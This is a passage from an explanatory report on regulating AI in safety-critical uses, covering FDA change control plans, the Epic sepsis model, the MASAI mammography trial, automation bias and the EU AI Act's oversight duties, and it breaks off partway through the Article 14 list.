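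Waymo could make its process much easier to test by publishing its predicted crash rates before each release. Its fifth criterion already produces these predictions for every release, broken down by severity. Anyone could then compare them with the crashes that followed. A series of accurate predictions, especially for new cities and new kinds of road, would be direct evidence that the process can be used to distinguish safe software from unsafe software.

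## Medical devices: approval, monitoring and controlled updates

Unlike Waymo, which decides for itself when new driving software is ready for the road, a company that wants to sell medical software in the United States usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It normally needs permission again for changes that could significantly affect safety. The agency has extensive experience with learned components. Its public list of AI-enabled devices grew from 950 in August 2024 to more than 1,250 in July 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the total at about 1,600, with more in radiology than in any other field.

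### Intended use and the routes to market

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. This intended use largely determines whether the FDA has authority over the product. It also limits what the company may sell afterwards, much as an operational domain limits where a driverless taxi may go. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the example of software that analyses images of skin lesions for a primary care provider. The company would need a new submission to offer it directly to patients, because the first review did not cover the risks of patients using it alone.

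The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Companies have three main routes to market:

| Route | Typical device | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective, on its own evidence |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no earlier equivalent | The same, under controls that the FDA sets for the new type |
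| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on the market | It is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier device, called the predicate |

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which Mesko attributes to its streamlined process. Once one company has a product that flags suspicious chest X-rays, a rival can use it as a predicate. The rival must show that its software has the same intended use and that any differences in technology raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. It usually does not have to run a trial on new patients.

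Approving a device based on its similarity to an earlier one, called a predicate, saves repeated work when the two are alike. But Boeing also argued from similarity when it cited a military tanker's record in support of the 737 MAX, and the differences between the aircraft led to fatal crashes. Two neural networks with the same purpose can fail on different patients, so a learned component needs its own test results even if its predicate has a good record.

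### A plan for changes that have not happened yet

Developers can retrain a model whenever they have new data, but many companies would leave an outdated model in use if every significant change needed a new submission. The FDA therefore lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and changes covered by the plan don't need a new submission. The agency proposed the idea in 2019 and accepted the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the FDA published detailed guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

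A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists a small number of specific changes, such as better detection or compatibility with another scanner. It says whether people or software will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must stay within the intended use.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the company sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance. Test data have to be separate from training data and should generally come from different sites.
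- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make a listed change, run the agreed tests and release the update without a new submission. It keeps records and tells users what changed. If the update fails its tests, the company does not release it and records the failure. The company may repeat the tests only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

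That last restriction matters because a bad update can pass by luck. Suppose a bad update has a 5 percent chance of passing any one test. A company that tried ten times with fresh data would have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one pass.

Manufacturers must follow an authorised plan, although the guidance itself is not binding. The FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and so illegal to sell.

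### Retraining a classifier for a new X-ray machine

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices examines chest X-rays of hospital patients who have feeding tubes. If an image probably shows a misplaced tube, the device moves that image up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model so that it catches more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones below are invented.

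Suppose the original model catches 85 percent of misplaced tubes, and the plan requires the company to show with a 95 percent confidence interval that the new version catches more than 90 percent. In the test, the new version catches 372 out of 400, or 93 percent. The lower end of the interval is

0.93 − 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400) ≈ 0.905

so the update passes. With only 100 test images, the same 93 percent would give a lower end of 0.88, and the update would fail.

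For the new X-ray machine, the plan requires performance statistically equivalent to that on the old ones. Say this means that the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie within 5 percentage points either way. On 400 images of misplaced tubes from the new machine, the model catches 364, or 91 percent. The difference is

−0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 400) ≈ −0.02 ± 0.038

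which runs from −5.8 to +1.8 points. The machine fails, even though the model did only slightly worse on it, because the test was too small to rule out a drop of more than 5 points. The company can release the retrained model for the old machines but cannot add the new one.

The company also has to check that the model has not become worse in other ways. For example, a model that flagged every X-ray would catch every misplaced tube but would be useless for setting priorities.

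In Michael Jordan's ultrasound story, nobody ran such a test when the scanner changed. A hospital can still buy a new machine without telling the software company, so the label has to list the machines the company has tested its software on.

In the FDA's example, the company also trains the model to detect a collapsed lung, and the model does this just as well. The company still needs a new submission because the plan did not include that function.

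The FDA wants each update compared with both the previous version and the original. If updates were compared only with the previous version, ten of them could each lower performance by one percentage point, pass a test that allows a loss of two, and leave the device ten points worse. The third update would fail the same test against the original, because the total loss would be three points.

The main weakness of these plans is that the company runs the tests and the FDA reviews only the method in advance. The agency asks how the company will monitor the device in use, detect worse performance in particular patient groups and, if necessary, go back to an earlier version. How well this works depends on how honestly the company looks for problems.

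### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which makes the electronic record software in many American hospitals, offered a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals used the model without FDA review. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

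Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published an outside test of the model in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases and raised alerts on 18 percent of all stays, NHLBI reports. The other figures in the table are calculated from these and rounded.

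| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,100 | about 6,900 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,800 | about 31,500 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm caught a third of sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. It did better than chance, since random alerts on 18 percent of stays would have caught 18 percent of cases. But many of the patients it caught were already getting attention. Healthcare IT News reports that 7 percent of patients with sepsis, or roughly 180 people, were missed by a clinician but identified by the model. Staff had to deal with alerts on about 6,900 stays to find them. In MedCity News (2021), the study's first author, Andrew Wong, said the model had "minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

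The model's AUC was 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis had a 63 percent chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. MedCity News misinterpreted the figure as the percentage of patients the model classified correctly.

Epic's and Michigan's results differ partly because they defined sepsis differently. Michigan used criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, while Epic based its definition on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but called its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as hospitals are meant to do before using it. In 2022, Epic revised its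 definition and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data.

The disagreement is about the specification. A billing code records what clinicians diagnosed and treated, so a model trained to predict it can do well by recognising patients who staff already suspect have sepsis. The model that used past spending as a stand-in for illness had the same kind of flaw, and more data would not have fixed either model. Training on local patients reduces distribution shift, but it gives each hospital a different model that somebody has to test there.

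An FDA review would probably have forced Epic to state an intended use and defend its definition of sepsis, but it might not have required a trial on new patients. Clinicians could ignore any alert and hospitals could switch the alarm off, so a lack of human control was not the main problem. Clinicians and hospitals did not know how often the alarm was wrong until someone compared it with patients' records, and many hospitals have no research team to do that.

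### Recalls of cleared devices

Some AI devices are recalled soon after the FDA authorises them, which suggests that its review does not reliably keep faulty devices off the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised through November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 percent, had 182 recall events, according to MedTech Dive. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were recalled more often.

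Some of these numbers are less informative than they look. The "vast majority" of recalled devices had never gone through a clinical trial, but that is also true of AI devices in general. When Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford reviewed public FDA summaries for 130 AI devices in 2021, 126 reported only retrospective tests, which use existing data, and 93 did not report testing at more than one site. The share of recalls in the first year is inflated because many of the devices, such as those authorised in 2024, were too new to have had a late recall. A fault that affects several devices can be counted several times. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

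A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, covers 903 devices and also finds more recalls where information on supporting clinical studies was missing. Devices with problems of incorrect use had an estimated recall rate 3.33 times as high as others, but the plausible range is 0.97 to 10.71, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The two studies draw on largely the same population of devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

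Both studies support treating missing clinical evidence as a warning sign. They do not show that requiring trials would prevent the recalls, because a company that skips trials may also be careless in other ways. Recalls are also a poor measure of safety, because nobody can recall a device until somebody notices a fault. The Epic alarm would not appear in either study because the FDA had never authorised it. Trials that compare doctors working with and without AI, such as those in breast cancer screening, are much better evidence.

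### Decision support after January 2026

Some software that advises health professionals is exempt from US medical device regulation. The exemption applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and is not meant to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, which is probably one reason why radiology products make up most of the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices.

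On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software is exempt from device rules. The main change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the agency does not intend to enforce those rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the FDA does not define. It still intends to oversee software that replaces clinical judgement or affects time-critical care, according to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026). A sepsis alarm would be hard to fit within the exemption, because sepsis is urgent and staff cannot easily check the reasons behind a proprietary score.

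Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes a more deregulatory approach and notes that the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA did not seek public comment and that the guidance never mentions AI.

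The change may matter most for language models, which often give one fluent answer. The exemption assumes that a clinician will check the reasoning, but research on automation bias gives good reason to doubt that busy people will always do so.

### Language models as medical devices

According to MedTech Dive, as of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It had given "breakthrough" status to a few, including tools that draft radiology reports. The FDA does not currently oversee general-purpose chatbots, even though many people ask them for medical advice.

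In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It proposes judging the risk of a generative function by how far it acts on its own and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Shaw ranks software in much the same way. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each combination of the two would require or how it relates to the three existing classes.

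Nobody can test a language model on every question a doctor might ask it, so the FDA suggests a "competency-based assessment" based on how doctors are assessed, through exams, supervision and public reporting. This is reasonable as a supplement, but a doctor's exam works partly because people who pass it tend to have many other abilities it does not test, and a model with the same score may lack some of them.

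Change control is also harder because many companies will build on a model that another developer may update at any time. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could be used to detect such updates, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. The FDA would still hold the device maker responsible for testing the finished product. A maker that cannot keep the underlying model fixed will struggle to promise that its test results still apply.

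The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Formal guidance could be months or years away.

### Faster access or stronger evidence

The case for lighter review is that delay also harms patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. To see when this argument works, suppose companies have 100 new tools, of which 90 each prevent 10 serious injuries a year and the other 10 each cause 50.

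| Policy | Net injuries prevented, first year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 900 − 500 = 400 | 400 |
| Review for a year, blocking all harmful tools | 0 | 900 |
| Release everything, remove harmful tools after six months | 900 − 250 = 650 | 900 |

Review overtakes unrestricted release before the end of the second year, but it never catches up with early release if monitoring finds the harmful tools within six months. The argument for lighter review therefore depends on good monitoring. The FDA is asking whether stronger monitoring could justify more uncertainty before release.

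Current monitoring looks inadequate. Michigan's data on the Epic alarm ended in October 2019, but the results did not come out until June 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that it is often unclear who has to make sure a tool keeps working. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible. Monitoring needs both developers and hospitals, because developers are better placed to test the model but only hospitals can see what happens to their patients.

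The FDA is testing earlier access through a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the recall study by Lee and colleagues, favours a stricter approach. In Optometry Times (2025), he calls for either proper human studies before release or "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work".

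Expiry dates on approvals make the most sense for tools whose mistakes a clinician has time to catch. They would let patients benefit early while giving the company a strong reason to collect evidence. For a tool that acts on its own, or whose errors could kill within hours, the human studies should come before approval.

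## Breast cancer screening: trials of doctors working with AI

Most medical AI reaches patients without a trial of how patients fare when doctors use it, but breast cancer screening is an exception. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Swedish radiologists checked the mammograms of about 53,000 women with AI and those of another 53,000 without it. The researchers then followed the women for two years to find out which cancers the radiologists had missed. MASAI is probably the best experiment so far on a planned division of work between people and a learned component.

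### How the AI's score divides the work

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Two readers miss fewer cancers than one, but radiologists are in short supply and more than 99 percent of the women screened do not have breast cancer.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how MASAI changed this at four sites in southwest Sweden. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The radiologists knew which group she was in, but she did not. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

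In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read them:

| Risk score | Readers | What the AI shows them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| Above 9.8 | Two | The same, plus a flag; readers should recall the woman unless it is an obvious false alarm |
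| None, because the software failed | Two | Nothing |

Radiologists could see the score from the start but turned on the marks only at the end of their own reading. Only a radiologist could recall or clear a woman, and difficult cases could go to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. When the software failed, the woman got the ordinary procedure, which is a good fallback because its performance was already known.

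### More cancers found with fewer readings

Hernström and colleagues published the screening results in 2025. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the two-year follow-up.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
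| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI found 29 percent more cancers than those without it, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, although its true size could plausibly be from 9 to 51 percent.

Finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to harm from unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. None of the increase came from the lowest-grade in situ tumours, which is reassuring but does not rule out overdiagnosis.

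### Why interval cancers are the closest measure of safety

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Some are cancers that radiologists could have found, and missing these is the most direct way screening fails a woman. Others start growing only after the mammogram, but random assignment should spread these evenly between the groups. Interval cancers are also typically more aggressive than other cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Deaths would be an even better measure than interval cancers, but MASAI was not set up to compare them.

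There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The plausible range for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI procedure "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20 percent increase, and it narrowly passed. This is reasonable evidence that halving the radiologists' reading did not make screening much less safe. The university's headline figure of 12 percent fewer interval cancers may be due to chance.

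The results for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, look stronger:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

This difference is statistically significant, but it may partly reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The two groups should have contained about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so were presumably present in the control group too, but undiagnosed. Some will be found at a later screening, in which case AI let doctors treat them earlier, and some may never have caused harm. Sensitivity counts both kinds as successes. Comparing the cancers found in each group at the next round of screening would help to show how many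 were of each kind.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

MASAI's totals combine cases where the AI helped and cases where it misled someone. Researchers can study the second kind separately in laboratory experiments.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

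| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the misleading cases right. This is strong evidence of automation bias, though not of how large the bias is in a clinic. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than real products are, and no patient depended on the answers. The percentages also come from different mammograms, rather than the same ones read with and without a suggestion.

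A newer study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, published in July 2026, used a real AI product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. On the cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared more with AI than without it.

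That matters for MASAI, because a low score removes the second reader and also gives the remaining one reason to expect no cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists had caught a score of 10. The other 13 percent would have gone to a single reader.

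Suppose that readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on those 13 percent, as it did in Chen's experiment. They would break even overall if it rose by about 5 points on the rest:

0.13 × 32 / 0.87 ≈ 4.8

So automation bias can seriously harm a minority of patients in a programme that finds more cancers overall. The calculation is rough, because MASAI's readers did get marks on images scored 8 or 9 and a laboratory test may exaggerate the effect. The women who are harmed are not the ones who benefit, and the average does not show who they are.

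### Whether doctors lose their own skill

A subtler risk is that doctors who use AI could get worse at finding disease without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on or off. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 patients they examined in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

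The drop is unlikely to be chance, but AI may not have caused it. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said the heavier workload could explain the result, and asked whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill within three months (comment to the UK's Science Media Centre, reprinted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). The doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients when the AI was on. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the AI should have made up for at least part of the loss, and it may have. But a change in patients or working conditions could also have lowered the detection rates both with and without the AI.

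Other studies do not show the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that detection without AI did not worsen over three years at one Japanese centre. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. Deskilling is plausible, and psychologists have long expected it, but nobody has yet established that it happens in these clinics.

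Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, a trial's control group will do worse than ordinary care, and the AI will look better than it is. This could have happened in MASAI, because its radiologists worked in both groups. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 without AI. The final totals imply about 4.5 per 1,000 among the remaining women in the control group. That later rate is based on fewer than 60 cancers, so the decline could easily be chance. Even if the control rate had stayed at 5.1, radiologists with AI would have found about 25 percent more cancers, so this effect could account for only a small part of the result.

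### When a person and an AI beat either one alone

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. It had no group in which the AI decided alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked at experiments that tested all three arrangements. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, using a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

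g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation describes how widely scores vary. Because g is measured in standard deviations, it can put results from different tests on one scale. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

The team repeated the exercise for generative AI in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 mostly new papers.

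| Person plus AI, compared with | g in 2024 | g in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Whichever of the two is better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone. If scores are normally distributed, a g of −0.35 means that a randomly chosen result from the combination beats one from the better partner about 40 percent of the time. The estimate of −0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis, because most experimenters didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

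The 2024 averages combine two opposite effects. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the software. This fits Bainbridge's warning about supervisors who have to judge a computer that makes better decisions than they do.

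A trial that Sánchez reviews shows the same problem in medicine. Fifty doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is old, and better models could widen the gap between doctors and the software.

These averages may understate how well people work with a tool once they have had time to learn its weaknesses. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment gave people about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. The combination of human and AI tended to do better in experiments that gave feedback (g = 0.12, compared with −0.17 without it), but the difference is uncertain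 and no experiment had deliberately varied the feedback.

Screening radiologists soon learn whether a woman they recalled had cancer, but they may not learn of a cancer they missed until a year or two later. They can therefore learn to distrust the AI's alarms much faster than its low scores.

### Which parts of MASAI's design might explain its result

Radiologists had less work because most images went to only one reader. Fewer readings would not by itself lead to more cancers being found, unless radiologists concentrate better when they have fewer images to read. They probably found more cancers at least partly because of what the AI showed them. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to create a "beneficial bias", making readers more suspicious of high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. This relies on the same tendency to follow the AI that misled the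 radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, but with software that is usually right.

A little evidence supports this explanation. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one reader plus AI found only 4 to 5 percent more cancers than two readers. In the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results during their own reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. But the studies also used different software, which could explain the smaller gain just as well.

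The radiologists' final say probably kept false positives down. They recalled only 39 percent of the women the AI flagged as extra-high risk. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. But a stricter cut-off might have worked much better, and MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a person can easily check its output, and a mark on an X-ray is far easier to check than a written diagnosis. The radiologists also had the time, experience and authority to disagree, which the pilots and drivers in earlier cases often lacked.

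MASAI tested all of this as one package, so its results can't separate the effects of the score, the marks, the instruction on flagged cases and the single reading. A follow-up trial could randomly hide the score on some low-risk images to test whether radiologists find more cancers when they can't see it. The trial would have to be large because, based on the Norwegian figures, 10,000 images with scores below 10 would contain only about seven cancers that ordinary double reading would catch.

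Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. They have good reason to copy the procedure that MASAI tested, but the software will change. In the Norwegian study, 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had caught received a score of 10 from a newer version of Transpara, up from 87.1 percent with the older one, but the newer version did no better on interval cancers. Each update also changes which women get a second reader. Regions could test the effects of an update by mixing known cancers with low scores into radiologists' ordinary work, which would reveal missed cancers within weeks instead of two years.

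## The EU AI Act: engineering duties and human oversight as law

The MASAI researchers chose to test how radiologists work with AI. In the European Union, the AI Act, a 2024 law, will require companies that sell AI systems it classes as "high-risk" to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It will also make much of the safety engineer's routine compulsory for these systems. Under a July 2026 amendment, the earliest of these duties start on 2 December 2027.

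A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, running power grids, and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices. A system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

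Some products are partly exempt. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write aviation rules. The July amendment gave machinery similar treatment. A learned guard on a machine with a rotating blade would therefore come under machinery law, and the European Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

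### The duties in Articles 9 to 15

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | What the provider must do | Closest counterpart in safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life and test it | Hazard analysis, risk assessment, verification |
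| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Specification of the training and test data |
| 11 | Write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | Safety case |
| 12 | Make the system record events automatically | Flight recorder |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions, including the system's limits | Operating manual, operational domain |
| 14 | Make effective human oversight possible | Controls and displays |
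| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance requirements, backup systems |

Article 9 requires the provider to consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Setting the thresholds in advance is good engineering practice because it prevents the provider from choosing a pass mark to fit the results.

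The Act sets no numerical thresholds for risk or accuracy. It requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and, under Article 15, accuracy to be "appropriate". One number could hardly suit every system the Act covers, from hiring software to power grids. But until someone supplies more detail, providers largely choose their own thresholds, as makers of driverless cars do under UL 4600. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal shortcomings in Article 15.

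### A monitoring system for a power grid

Suppose a company sells software that looks for anomalies in measurements from a high-voltage grid and recommends that operators shift load or disconnect a line. The company must first determine whether the software is a safety component. Under the amended definition, it is if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or efficiency, not safety, doesn't count.

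In *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to draft guidelines, the European Commission treats an anomaly detector as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. It treats another anomaly detector as outside the high-risk class because a human operator checks the results and the software only enriches the operator's decision. This distinction is hard to apply because both detectors inform a person who then decides, so a provider could easily argue that its product is not high-risk.

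The Commission also excludes software that warns the control centre of coming outages, partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. But a missed warning can be dangerous if operators rely on the software and have stopped looking for trouble themselves. In cases like these, having a person involved helps to take a system out of the high-risk class, and the provider then has no duty under Article 14 to make sure that the person can oversee it.

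If the grid software is high-risk, its provider might set a threshold of missing fewer than 1 percent of dangerous overloads. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 test overloads without a miss. A well-run grid has few real overloads, so most of the test cases would have to come from simulation, and the provider would have to justify the simulator.

Article 10 also requires providers to identify gaps in their data and to take account of the geographical and functional setting where the software will run. For example, training data from a grid supplied mostly by gas plants may include few of the sudden swings in supply that occur on a grid with many wind farms.

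The provider declares the software's accuracy in the instructions and protects the software against attacks, such as false measurements fed to it. Under Article 15, the provider can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. In a power grid, conventional relays that disconnect an overloaded line could serve as a backup, since they do not depend on the learned component.

Before selling the software, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers of grid systems do this themselves, without an outside body. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks its design and development process.

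A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that the FDA reviews a plan before a company can use it, whereas here the provider approves its own. The Commission can later require outside assessment for grid systems, and would have good reason to do so if self-assessment misses serious faults.

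### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. It can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
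- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

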